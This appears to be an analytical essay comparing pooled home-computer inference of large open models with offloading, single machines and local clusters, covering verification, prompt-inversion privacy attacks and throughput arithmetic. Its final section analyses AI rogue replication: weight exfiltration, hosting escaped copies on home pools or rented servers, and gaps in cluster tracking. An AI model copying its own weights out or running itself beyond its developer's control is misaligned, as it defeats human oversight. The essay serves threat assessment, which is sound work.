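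A verifier normally needs the whole model, but no machine in a home pool can hold it. *VeriLLM* (2025) splits the work so that each verifier recomputes only its own segment of the model. The spare machines that protect against dropouts already hold the right layers and could do this when idle.

These methods add little enough overhead to be practical against cheating for profit. They are much weaker against someone who wants to change one particular answer, because a random check will probably miss the change. Even a full check happens after the machine has produced the text, and by then an agent may already have run the altered code. A user who can't accept that risk has to wait for the check before acting on each output, which adds delay.

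### Who can read the conversation?

Encryption protects messages on their way between homes, even from the relay, but not from the members, because each machine has to decrypt the activations it receives before it can compute with them. Even without a clever attack, the owner of the first machine can read the prompt if it arrives as text, and the owner of the last machine can read the answer if that machine picks the tokens.

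The machines in between receive only activations, which are lists of numbers, but their owners can still recover most of the text. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Llama-65B split among four participants, the last of whom is a spy. The spy computes its layers correctly and records the activations it receives. Since the model's weights are public, it can search for a text that would produce the same activations. It adjusts a guess until the two nearly match, turns the result into real tokens and tests the most likely candidates against the recording. This recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, even though the activations had already passed through three quarters of the model. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%.

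There is a theoretical reason to expect such attacks to keep improving. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different activations. Later layers therefore still contain the information needed to identify the text, although the search gets harder with depth.

The available defenses are poor. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of the tokens after random noise was added to the activations, and they found that standard defenses either ruined the output or took too much time. Private fine-tuning didn't help much. They recovered 85.4% of the tokens from a model whose adjustments the spy only partly knew. Keeping the first two layers at home, as Cunningham did, probably isn't enough either, since the spy in the Llama test sat behind far more layers than that. Cunningham also reviews hardware that shields data from the machine's owner, which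 every home would need, and cryptographic methods that compute on hidden data, which add a lot of computing and communication.

Privacy therefore has the weakest remedy of these problems. A public pool is acceptable for text that anyone may read, such as training data or open-source code. For anything sensitive, Borzunov and colleagues advise using only trusted servers or setting up a separate network. To run GLM-5.3 that way, a group of friends would have to supply all the graphics cards, plus spares.

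## When does pooling beat running a model on one machine?

A pool of home computers can lose a machine at any moment, and its members can read each other's text, so pooling is worthwhile only if it offers something people can't get from their own computers. Without a pool, one computer can run the large model by offloading most of it to ordinary memory or disk. A few computers in one room can also share the model over a local network, or each computer can run a smaller model that fits on its own graphics card.

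### Offloading in 2023

Borzunov and colleagues tested offloading as the main alternative to Petals. An RTX 3090 gaming card that loaded BLOOM from main memory produced 0.043 tokens per second, or one every 23 seconds. Ten such cards holding BLOOM together gave each of ten users 0.34 to 1.17 tokens per second, depending on the network. Pooling was 8 to 27 times as fast for each user, with the same type of card.

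BLOOM is dense, so generating each token requires all 176 GB of its weights. The fastest connection between main memory and a graphics card carried 32 GB per second, so loading the weights took at least 5.5 seconds per token. In the first Petals paper, Borzunov and colleagues estimated that loading them from the fastest disks would take at least 22 seconds per token.

Offloading did much better on bulk work, because a card that has loaded a layer can apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next one. With batches of 64 texts, offloading processed 109 tokens per second for each user, while the pool processed 131 at 1 Gbit/s and 17 to 28 at 100 Mbit/s. Even in 2023, pooling over ordinary home connections beat offloading for generating text but not for processing it in bulk.

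### Loading only the experts a token needs

Mixture-of-experts models make offloading much more practical. colibri, a free program for running very large models on ordinary computers, keeps the parts that every token uses in memory and reads the experts from disk when the router selects them. Its developer's page *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* gives the sizes for GLM-5.3, which has 75 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight per layer for each token. At 4 bits, an expert takes up 21.2 MB, so each token uses about 12.7 GB of the more than 400 GB of experts. The program needs only about 13.6 GB of memory.

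The time per token then depends on the disk and on how many of the needed experts are already in memory:

```
time per token = 12.7 GB × (1 − share already in memory) ÷ disk speed + computing time
```

A disk that reads 3 GB per second needs 4.2 seconds per token if no experts are in memory, and 1.4 seconds if two thirds of them are. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes a similar test. A desktop computer with 128 GB of memory and a 3 GB/s disk ran GLM-5.2 at 0.31 tokens per second, with about 68% of the needed experts already in memory. Skipping the least important experts raised the speed to 0.42 tokens per second. In the faster run, waiting for the disk took 40% of the time and the experts' arithmetic took 47%, so even eliminating the wait wouldn't have doubled the speed.

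Results for other computers vary widely. According to colibri, a laptop with 25 GB of memory starts at 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second, while a 128 GB computer with the same processor as the one in the Sleeping Robots test reached 1.83. The program records which experts a user's work uses most, so it gets faster with use. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*, a version for another program, ran at about 0.4 tokens per second on a PC with a 16 GB gaming card and 30 GB of main memory.

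Some faster results come from smaller models or shortcuts. Willison (2026) reported in March that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 ran at about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. A few days earlier, Willison had described a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that ran at more than 5.5 tokens per second on a laptop with 48 GB. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Flash-MoE* pointed out that the Qwen version stored weights at 2 bits and used four experts per token instead of the usual ten.

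The pool of 19 gaming cards in the earlier examples is clearly faster than one computer that reads experts from disk. The pool would run GLM-5.3 at 3.1 tokens per second. To match that with an 11 GB/s disk, among the fastest that consumers can buy, one computer would have to hold 72% of the needed experts in memory already and spend no time computing.

### Enough memory for the whole model

The pool loses this advantage once a single computer can hold the whole model in memory. One user in the discussion of Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, a compressed release of the open model, reported running the 3-bit version at 4.21 tokens per second on a workstation with 384 GB of main memory and a 32 GB gaming card. On an Apple computer with 512 GB of unified memory, inferencerlabs' *GLM 5.2 MLX Q4i* ran at about 15.8 tokens per second. The main and graphics processors share unified memory, so the graphics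 processor can use nearly all of it directly.

| How GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 runs | Tokens/s |
|---|---|
| 25 GB laptop, experts on disk | 0.05–0.1 |
| PC with 16 GB card and 30 GB of memory, experts on disk | 0.4 |
| 128 GB desktop, experts partly on disk | 0.3–1.8 |
| 19 gaming cards in 19 homes (calculated) | 3.1 |
| 384 GB workstation with one gaming card | 4.2 |
| 512 GB Apple computer | 15.8 |

The same kind of Apple computer can also serve several people at once. oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, a benchmark of the equally large GLM-5, shows 17.1 tokens per second for one request and a total of 44.1 for eight at once. With 16,000 tokens of context, a single request slows to 12.9 tokens per second, still four times the pool's speed.

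Joining the 19-card pool would make no sense for anyone who owns such a computer. But few people do, since most systems in the Steam survey have 16 or 32 GB of main memory. A commenter on Hacker News says that Apple now sells the M3 generation only with up to 96 GB and that used machines with more memory cost about $14,000. For most households, the realistic choice is between joining a pool and running the model from disk, and the pool is roughly 8 times as fast as the PC with 30 GB of memory.

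A pool can also read prompts faster than some single computers that generate text faster than the pool does. The 384 GB workstation took 85 seconds to read a prompt of 1,312 tokens. At that rate, a 10,000-token prompt would take 11 minutes. Even with 20 Mbit/s uplinks, the 19-card pool could pass the 10,000-token prompt from machine to machine in about 77 seconds, if the cards could process it that quickly. The Apple computer would need a little over a minute to read it.

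### Why guessing ahead helps only the pool

Speculative decoding increases pooling's advantage over offloading. Guessing tokens ahead reduces the number of passes through the model, but the guessed tokens need experts of their own. A pool already has all the experts in graphics memory and spends most of its time waiting on the network, so making fewer passes helps a lot. A computer that reads experts from disk or slow memory spends its time loading them, and it has to load more of them for the guessed tokens.

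Sleeping Robots found this with GLM-5.2's built-in draft layer. Each pass yielded an average of 2.67 tokens, but the computer had to load about 914 experts per token instead of 331, and the speed fell from 0.42 to 0.29 tokens per second. The same problem cut the speed of the user's 384 GB workstation from 4.2 to 1.4 tokens per second. By contrast, continuous guessing raised the speed of Shard's six-card pool from about 2 to 30 tokens per second, twice the speed of the 512 GB Apple computer.

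Pooling also keeps its advantage when a model is too large for any home computer's memory. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB. Even with a disk that delivers 6.3 GB per second, colibri needs about 9.4 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply would take 78 minutes. The chain of 93 gaming cards from the earlier example could write the same reply in about 12 minutes, and 24 cards with 96 GB each could do it in about three. But it would be difficult to find 93 people who leave their computers on at the same time.

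Heavier compression can let a model fit in memory instead of running from disk, but it lowers its quality. inferencerlabs found that its version of GLM-5.1, compressed to 4.8 bits per weight, chose the same token as the original 97.7% of the time. For GLM-5.2, Unsloth reports about 82% at 2 bits and 76% at 1 bit, apparently on a similar measure. At 82%, nearly one token in five differs from the original's choice, though a different token isn't always worse. The 2-bit version takes up about 240 GB, so it would fit on 12 gaming cards instead of 19 and would also run faster on a pool.

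### A few machines in one room

Putting the machines in one room removes nearly all the network delay without requiring one very large computer. In *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, four small desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each, connected by 200 Gbit/s cables, ran the 4-bit model at 6.28 tokens per second. Another owner of the same hardware gave the machines a faster way to exchange data, but the speed of a single conversation didn't change because the limit was the machines' own memory and processors. Guessing the next tokens from sequences that had already appeared in the text raised the speed on highly repetitive text from about 6.5 to 24 tokens per second, but new text still came at about 6.8.

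These computers served several users poorly. They produced 9.07 tokens per second in total with four requests at once, and only 8.50 with eight. The software passed requests through the chain without keeping all four machines busy, so it lost most of the possible gain from serving several users.

At 6.28 tokens per second, each token takes 159 ms. If the four computers were in four homes with 15 ms per hop, a loop through all of them would add 60 ms, and the speed would fall only to about 4.6 tokens per second. A few large machines therefore lose little speed by being apart, provided that the software is written for it. According to its README, *mesh llm* reduced its network round trips per token from 558 to 8. On a local network, 558 round trips may be tolerable, but at 20 ms each they would add about 11 seconds per token.

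Four Mac Studios with RDMA ran a trillion-parameter model at 28 tokens per second, which is faster than any of these, but they cost almost $40,000. The computers in an office or a university lab might do nearly as well as a dedicated cluster if they had enough memory. A typical household has too few machines to hold GLM-5.3, so it would have to choose a smaller model or use computers outside the home.

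### Sending whole requests to one machine

Several projects avoid splitting a model whenever they can. They send each request to a computer that can answer it alone, which makes network delay almost irrelevant. Suppose messages take 40 ms each way between the user and a computer that writes 30 tokens per second. The user waits an extra 80 ms for the first token, but the rest arrive at 30 per second because the computer doesn't have to hear from the user between tokens.

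Mesh LLM splits a model across machines only if no single machine can hold it. It chooses the machines with the shortest round trips first and excludes any above 80 ms from the split, though these can still send requests. The cap doesn't limit the total delay, which grows with each machine added. At 40 ms per hop, a loop of two machines can produce at most 12.5 tokens per second, and a loop of six about 4.

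For mixture-of-experts models, the Mesh LLM README describes another way to avoid network traffic. Each machine receives the parts of the model that every token uses, a shared set of the most important experts, and some experts of its own. The software assigns each conversation to one machine, which can write whole answers alone. But the model's router can choose only from the experts on that machine, so the user gets a reduced version of the model.

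The reduction would be severe on a gaming card. With GLM-5.3, the parts that every token uses take up 10.6 GB, which leaves about 13 GB on a 24 GB card, enough for eight of the 256 experts in each layer. The model uses eight per layer for every token, so every token would go through the same eight. A computer with 256 GB of memory could hold about 150 experts per layer. A July 2026 article about *mesh llm* describes splitting its largest models by layers instead, including mixture-of-experts models. This is slower across a network but keeps the model intact.

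Nvidia's Personal AI Router (PAIR) connects computers on a home network but never splits a model between them. TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026) covered its launch in September. Each computer stores its own models, and PAIR sends each application request to a computer that is online, has the right model and isn't busy with other work, such as a game. Nvidia says that more machines let a user run more requests at once but don't make any single request faster.

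PAIR is aimed at agents that divide a task among several subagents. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, five subagents used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to go through a made-up household inbox and write a plan for the week. This took 18 minutes on one laptop and 8 minutes 48 seconds on three computers. If all three had been equally fast, the times would imply that about 23% of the work had to happen in sequence, which would limit the speedup to about 4.3 times with any number of computers. One of the added computers had an RTX 5090, which is probably faster than the laptop, so the sequential share may be higher. NVIDIA calls the test unofficial and doesn't promise similar gains elsewhere.

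Companies that pay people for the use of their idle PCs also focus on models that need little or no splitting. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two newcomers in September 2026, both targeting smaller open models. Evolving Edge, from Austin, was running an open beta and distributes jobs with software that data centers also use. Far Labs, from Abu Dhabi, was about to launch a service that divides a model among several machines and promises a latency of 100 ms or less. It is unclear from the article what the 100 ms covers, but if each hop took that long, a chain of 19 machines would need about two seconds per token.

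FAR Labs says that its network routes requests to suitable graphics cards and that customers pay for verified work. Salad, an older platform, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day, so many owners are willing to take part. It is less clear whether newer platforms such as FAR Labs can make money.

Volunteer networks use credits instead of payment. According to a commenter in the Hacker News discussion, people who contribute a computer to AI Horde earn credits, which they need for answers longer than 512 tokens. A computer counts as trusted only after it has run for a week in total. Both rules are easier to apply when each computer does complete jobs, because it is clear which computer did each job.

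### Nineteen cards, used in different ways

The 19 gaming cards with 24 GB each could hold one copy of GLM-5.3 or 19 copies of a smaller model. One such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. In colibri's tables, its 4-bit version writes 104.8 tokens per second on a compact 24 GB workstation card. A large gaming card would probably be faster.

The table compares the options, assuming 20 ms of computing per token for GLM-5.3, 15 ms per hop between homes and 0.3 ms per hop within a room. The offloading row assumes each PC performs like the one with a 16 GB card.

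| Use of the 19 PCs | One conversation | All PCs together |
|---|---|---|
| One GLM-5.3 across 19 homes | 3.1 tokens/s | up to 150 with 20 Mbit/s uplinks |
| GLM-5.3 from disk on every PC | 0.4 | 8 |
| One GLM-5.3 on all 19 PCs in one room | up to 38 | depends on memory for conversations |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every PC | 105 | 2,000 |

The 38 tokens per second for one room is a theoretical maximum, and real software may be much slower. For example, colibri reached only about 9 tokens per second with six RTX 5090 cards that held all the experts of GLM-5.2.

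In a single conversation, the small model is 34 times as fast as the internet pool, and it needs only one card. It finishes a 50,000-token agent task in 8 minutes, while the pool takes 4.5 hours. If one PC drops out, the other 18 continue as before, and nobody else has to see the user's text. Sleeping Robots measured a similar gap on the 128 GB desktop, where an older Qwen model of the same size as the small model ran at 33.5 tokens per second and GLM-5.2 ran at 0.42.

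The pool's total output depends on how many people use it. When it has one user, the 19 small copies together generate about 640 times as many tokens as the large model. If the pool serves about 50 conversations at once and their prompts use little of the uplink capacity, it could approach its ceiling of 150 tokens per second, which would reduce the ratio to about 13. Each small copy could also serve several users, which would raise the ratio again.

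### What the small copies cannot do

These speeds matter only if the small model can do the task. Unsloth's *GLM-5* reports that the first model of GLM-5.3's size scored 50.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), 75.9% on BrowseComp (long web searches), and 61.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). That model scored about 8 points higher than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on each of the first two tests and 28 points higher on the third.

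GLM-4.7 was also large, with 355 billion parameters, and better training accounts for part of the gain. These gaps therefore don't measure the effect of size alone, and a recent 35-billion-parameter model may beat an older one many times its size. But the gaps fit a general pattern in which weaker models fall further behind on long tasks because errors add up. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time. At 99% per step, this falls to 37%, and at 95% to less than 1%.

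Fast models can compensate by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table uses the two ratios from the 19-card example, 13 attempts when the large model's pool is full and 640 when it has one user:

| Chance per attempt | 13 attempts | 640 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | nearly 100% |
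| 5% | 49% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If attempts failed independently, 13 attempts by a small model that solves a task one time in five would beat a large model that solves it 90% of the time. But copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so this calculation favors the small model too much. If the model lacks a fact or misunderstands a method, the 640th attempt is likely to fail the same way as the first. A web search can supply a missing fact, but it can't give the model the skill to use it.

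Someone or something also has to recognize the right attempt. This is easy when the attempt is a program and a complete set of tests can check it, and often possible when the answer is a fact that is hard to find but simple to verify. For a difficult expert question, checking an answer can take as much knowledge as writing it. Picking the most common answer doesn't always help. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be picked.

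Even a good test can pass mostly wrong attempts when correct ones are rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the test wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. Among 640 attempts, an average of about six bad ones and 0.6 good ones pass, so an attempt that passes is right only about 9% of the time. The large model may need just one attempt, which makes its slowness easier to accept.

Teams of small models have similar limits. When a small model is uncertain, Mesh LLM can query two other models and add whichever answer arrives first to the prompt. Models from different developers may make different mistakes, so this should help more than querying the same model again. But the README doesn't report how much the answers improve, and NVIDIA's demonstration with five subagents measured only time. Dividing a task helps when its parts are independent and the small model can do each one,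 but it doesn't help with a step that none of the models can do.

The two approaches can also work together, because a pool processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. The small copies could each write a 2,000-token answer, and the PCs could then load their layers of GLM-5.3 and use it to judge the answers. Loading 20 GB from a 3 GB/s disk takes about 7 seconds. With 20 Mbit/s uplinks, passing ten answers through the chain would take a little over two minutes, while writing a single answer with the large model would take 11 minutes. A one-word verdict on each answer would add very little time, but if the model reasoned for 500 tokens before each verdict, judging the answers one at a time would add almost three minutes per answer.

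## What follows for an AI trying to run outside data centers?

So far, the members of a pool have been people who choose to share their computers. AI safety researchers also ask whether a model could keep itself running on computers its developer doesn't control, which they call autonomous or rogue replication. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the threat gets too little attention, and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

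*RepliBench*, a set of 86 test tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. The five leading models they tested in 2025 posed no credible threat but succeeded at many of the tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. Even a model with all four abilities would need hardware that can run it at a useful speed, which some people think only data centers have.

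### Why some people are reassured

Their argument dates from the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They estimated that running GPT-4 took about 128 H100s joined by very fast links. They argued that 4,000 home computers, each with an RTX 2060 gaming card from 2019 and an upload speed between 30 and 1,000 Mbit/s, couldn't run even one copy of GPT-4 at a usable speed, because each machine would have to send its activations through a slow uplink. The whole pool might be no faster than a single card that keeps its intermediate results on disk.

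If that is right, an escaped model can only move to another data center, where the owner can find it and switch it off. Governments could limit the danger by keeping track of every cluster large enough to host a dangerous model. Home computers would catch up eventually, but slowly. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, computing power will take 25 years to become 1,000 times cheaper.

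### Testing the argument

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so suppose its weights take up 1 TB. The standard RTX 2060 has 6 GB of memory, so one copy needs at least 167 cards. The pool of 4,000 cards has plenty of memory, enough for 23 copies.

The amount of data is a smaller problem than the argument suggests. If activations are as large as GPT-3's, at 24 KiB per token, one upload takes 6.6 ms at 30 Mbit/s and 0.2 ms at 1,000 Mbit/s. Latency of 15 ms per hop costs more at either speed:

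| Time per token, 167 machines | 30 Mbit/s | 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Upload | 1.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Total | 3.6 s | 2.5 s |

The pool would therefore generate about 0.3 to 0.4 tokens per second, and a 500-token reply would take 21 to 30 minutes. The argument is right that this is too slow for a chat, but most of the delay comes from the number of machines. Slow uplinks cause less than a third of it, even on the worst connections.

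These times are optimistic because they leave out computing. If the model is dense, computing would add about 3 seconds per token, since each RTX 2060 needs about 18 ms to read 6 GB from its own memory. A 1 TB model with 100 layers would also have 10 GB in each layer, more than a card can hold, so the software would have to split every layer in two and the pool would need 200 cards.

The comparison with a single card is much too pessimistic about the pool, because one card would have to load the weights from disk for every token. Loading 1 TB at 3 GB per second takes five and a half minutes, while the pool would need less than 7 seconds per token, including computation. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its weights per token, the single card would need about 33 seconds and the pool about 4.

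Guessing ahead would raise the pool's speed to 3.8 tokens per second, using the earlier formula for continuous guessing with a 2.5-second ring, 13 ms per guess and a 90% acceptance rate. That is close to reading speed, if the cards can process the guesses that fast. Dropouts would be a bigger obstacle. Even if each machine has a 99% chance of staying on for an hour, the chance that all 167 do is 19%, so the pool would need spare machines for every stage.

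Computers can host a leading model without a very fast connection between them, so the argument fails in its more general form. Shard ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at about 30 tokens per second on six workstation cards in different US states, though each card has 16 times as much memory as an RTX 2060.

A 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 200 GB at 4 bits, far more than a phone, a tablet and a laptop have between them. Some people underestimate this problem when they expect malicious software to run such a model across ordinary home devices, or consider it trivial to split a very large model between those three. On 6 GB cards, the 405-billion-parameter model would need at least 34 machines and take about 1.1 seconds per token, including latency and computing. That is possible in principle, but it is slow and depends on every owner leaving their computer on.

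### How fast does an AI need to be?

For a model that works alone, a usable speed depends on the task rather than on how fast a person reads. At 0.4 tokens per second, it would write about 34,000 tokens a day and finish a 50,000-token agent task in 35 hours. It could write a long program over several weeks, but it could hardly compete with anyone who reacts quickly. Defenders using a commercial service at 40 to 115 tokens per second would get output 100 to 300 times as fast in each conversation.

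The pool could also run many conversations at once. If each copy of the model used 200 cards instead of 167, every card would have 1 GB free for KV caches, and the 4,000 cards would hold 20 copies. At 30 Mbit/s, each copy could produce about 150 tokens per second, or 3,000 in total. To reach that total, the pool would have to run about 13,000 conversations at once, each receiving one token every 4.3 seconds. Commercial services would produce as much text in 26 to 75 conversations. With caches as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, the memory would allow about 4,000 tokens per conversation, which is very short for an agent. The pool's total output would therefore be useful only for work that divides into many short, independent parts.

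### Twenty servers on ordinary data-center internet

A calculation by Wijk, who does threat modeling at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a much higher speed than the home-computer argument. It is his own quick estimate and not METR's. He assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, of which a quarter work on any one token. Its weights take up about 10 TB, ten times as much as in the GPT-4 example. He divided it among 20 servers with eight H100s each, connected at 1 GB per second:

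```
data per token        = 32,768 numbers × 1 byte ≈ 33 KB
link limit            = 1 GB/s ÷ 33 KB ≈ 30,000 tokens/s
realistic rate        = half of that ≈ 15,000 tokens/s

arithmetic per server = 2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20)
                      = 250 billion operations per token
at 15,000 tokens/s    = 3.75 quadrillion operations per second
```

The arithmetic includes a factor of 2 because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. The result is about 20 to 25% of what eight H100s can do, so the links would slow the servers but leave them usable. Wijk calls 1 GB/s borderline. A model that uses a smaller share of its weights for each token would leave the processors idle more of the time, since each token would need less arithmetic but the same amount of data.

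The same model would be far slower on home connections. An upload speed of 20 Mbit/s, or 2.5 MB per second, is 1/400 of what Wijk assumed. At that speed, the limit falls from 30,000 to about 76 tokens per second, or 38 with his allowance for realistic use. Each server would then use about a thousandth of its computing power or less. In this case the uplink is the problem, as in the home-computer argument, because thousands of conversations have to share it.

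The 15,000 tokens per second are also a total for all conversations. If the 20 servers were 15 ms apart, latency would add 0.3 seconds per token. Reading the weights would add almost 0.1 seconds, so one conversation would get about 2.5 tokens per second. The servers would have to handle about 6,000 conversations at once to reach the total. Putting the servers in the same city would make each conversation several times faster.

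The 160 H100 chips would cost about $4.3 million at the 2023 price of roughly $27,000 each, and each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so these are not consumer devices. NVLink joins the eight chips inside each server, so the design still depends on very fast links over short distances. The estimate shows that a very large model doesn't have to be in one building, but it isn't evidence that home computers could run it.

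The table gives the smallest number of machines that could hold a model of each of three sizes, and the latency per token at 15 ms per hop. The machine counts don't include memory for KV caches, which is one reason Wijk's estimate is 20 servers instead of 16.

| Machine | 15 GB model | 1 TB model | 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB gaming card | 3 machines, 0.05 s | 167 machines, 2.5 s | 1,667 machines, 25 s |
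| 24 GB gaming card | 1 machine, no hops | 42 machines, 0.6 s | 417 machines, 6.3 s |
| 96 GB workstation card | 1 machine, no hops | 11 machines, 0.2 s | 105 machines, 1.6 s |
| Server with eight H100s (640 GB) | 1 machine, no hops | 2 machines, 0.03 s | 16 machines, 0.2 s |

METR concluded in 2024 that there were no decisive barriers to large-scale rogue replication. The limits of home connections don't contradict this, because a rogue model could also run on rented or purchased AI servers, where slow uplinks don't matter. METR's conclusion is also weaker than a prediction that replication will happen, so someone can accept it and still expect rogue models to get only a small share of the world's chips.

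### Is a large model too expensive to host?

Critics replied that the real barrier is money. One reaction to Kimi K3's release in July 2026 was that open weights are irrelevant if running the model "costs a small data centre" (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*).

Kimi K3's published files take up 1.56 TB, which fits in the memory of just three servers with eight H100s each. At the 2023 price, the 24 chips would cost about $650,000, which is still far beyond a household's budget. Setting up the servers also takes skill.

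A rogue model that has to pay for its own computing competes with companies and governments that want the same chips, can use them more efficiently and often have better models. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 might have made a fortune, but a business built on it today would lose to competitors with current models. By this reasoning, a rogue model has to keep improving as its competitors' models do.

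This is a good reason to expect rogue models to remain few, but it only applies if they have to earn enough to cover their costs in open competition. A person who wants to run one can pay for it, and a model can do damage without being profitable or the best available. Falling costs also make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, though they don't help a model outcompete its rivals, whose costs fall too.

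Getting the weights is a separate obstacle. Anyone can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but the strongest models' weights are secret, so a copy would first have to get out of the developer's data center. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, this is hard for current models partly because the files are so large. A home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s would take 4.6 days to send 1 TB and 46 days to send 10 TB.

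### Harm from models that fit on one chip

All these arguments depend on dangerous models being large. Puri (2026) questions this in *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organization RAND. Puri studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which take up at most 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A single gaming card with 24 GB can run such a model, so latency and upload speed don't limit it.

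Puri's first piece of evidence comes from the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. If the size needed to match a 1 TB model fell as quickly, a 10 GB model could match it after two years, without the 25-year wait for cheaper chips. However, 35% is a modest score, and the trend may not hold for harder abilities. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

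For the second part, Puri took past cases of disinformation, fraudulent email, voice cloning and faked images, and estimated the computing that AI would need to produce the same amount of material. The estimates are based on measurements on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, and allow for uncertainty about factors such as text length and image size. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle most of the estimated range for every type of campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

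The measurements used 16-bit weights. At that precision, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, which is more than a V100 can hold, so the largest models in the study would need either several chips or the kind of compression that home users already apply.

The weaker point is the claim that models this small are good enough, which Puri admits is "not totally proven" for the campaigns in the study. Some evidence supports it, such as an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But persuading someone with a text is much easier than running a long operation without help.

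Puri's cases also have a human in charge, who chooses the target, sets up the software and corrects mistakes. A model that replicates by itself has to do all of this alone, and small models are weakest at long tasks. The paper is good evidence that criminals don't need a data center, but it provides little evidence about whether a small model could survive without a human operator. If the skills for replication do fit into 30 billion parameters, the speed of home connections would not matter.

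### What tracking large clusters would miss

The proposal to track every cluster that can host a dangerous model depends on how many chips such a model needs. A site with thousands of chips is fairly easy to track, a site with around a hundred is harder, and nearly any building could house around ten. GLM-5.3 at 4 bits already fits on a single server with eight H100s, and it is far more capable than GPT-4, which supposedly needed 128 chips. Tracking could still cover the largest secret models if they continue to need much more hardware than a single server.

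Lowering the limit wouldn't work well for small models. Puri measured the computing needed for the harmful campaigns and for ordinary uses of AI, such as protein research, call-center transcription and the training of product recommendation systems. Each ordinary use needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary uses.
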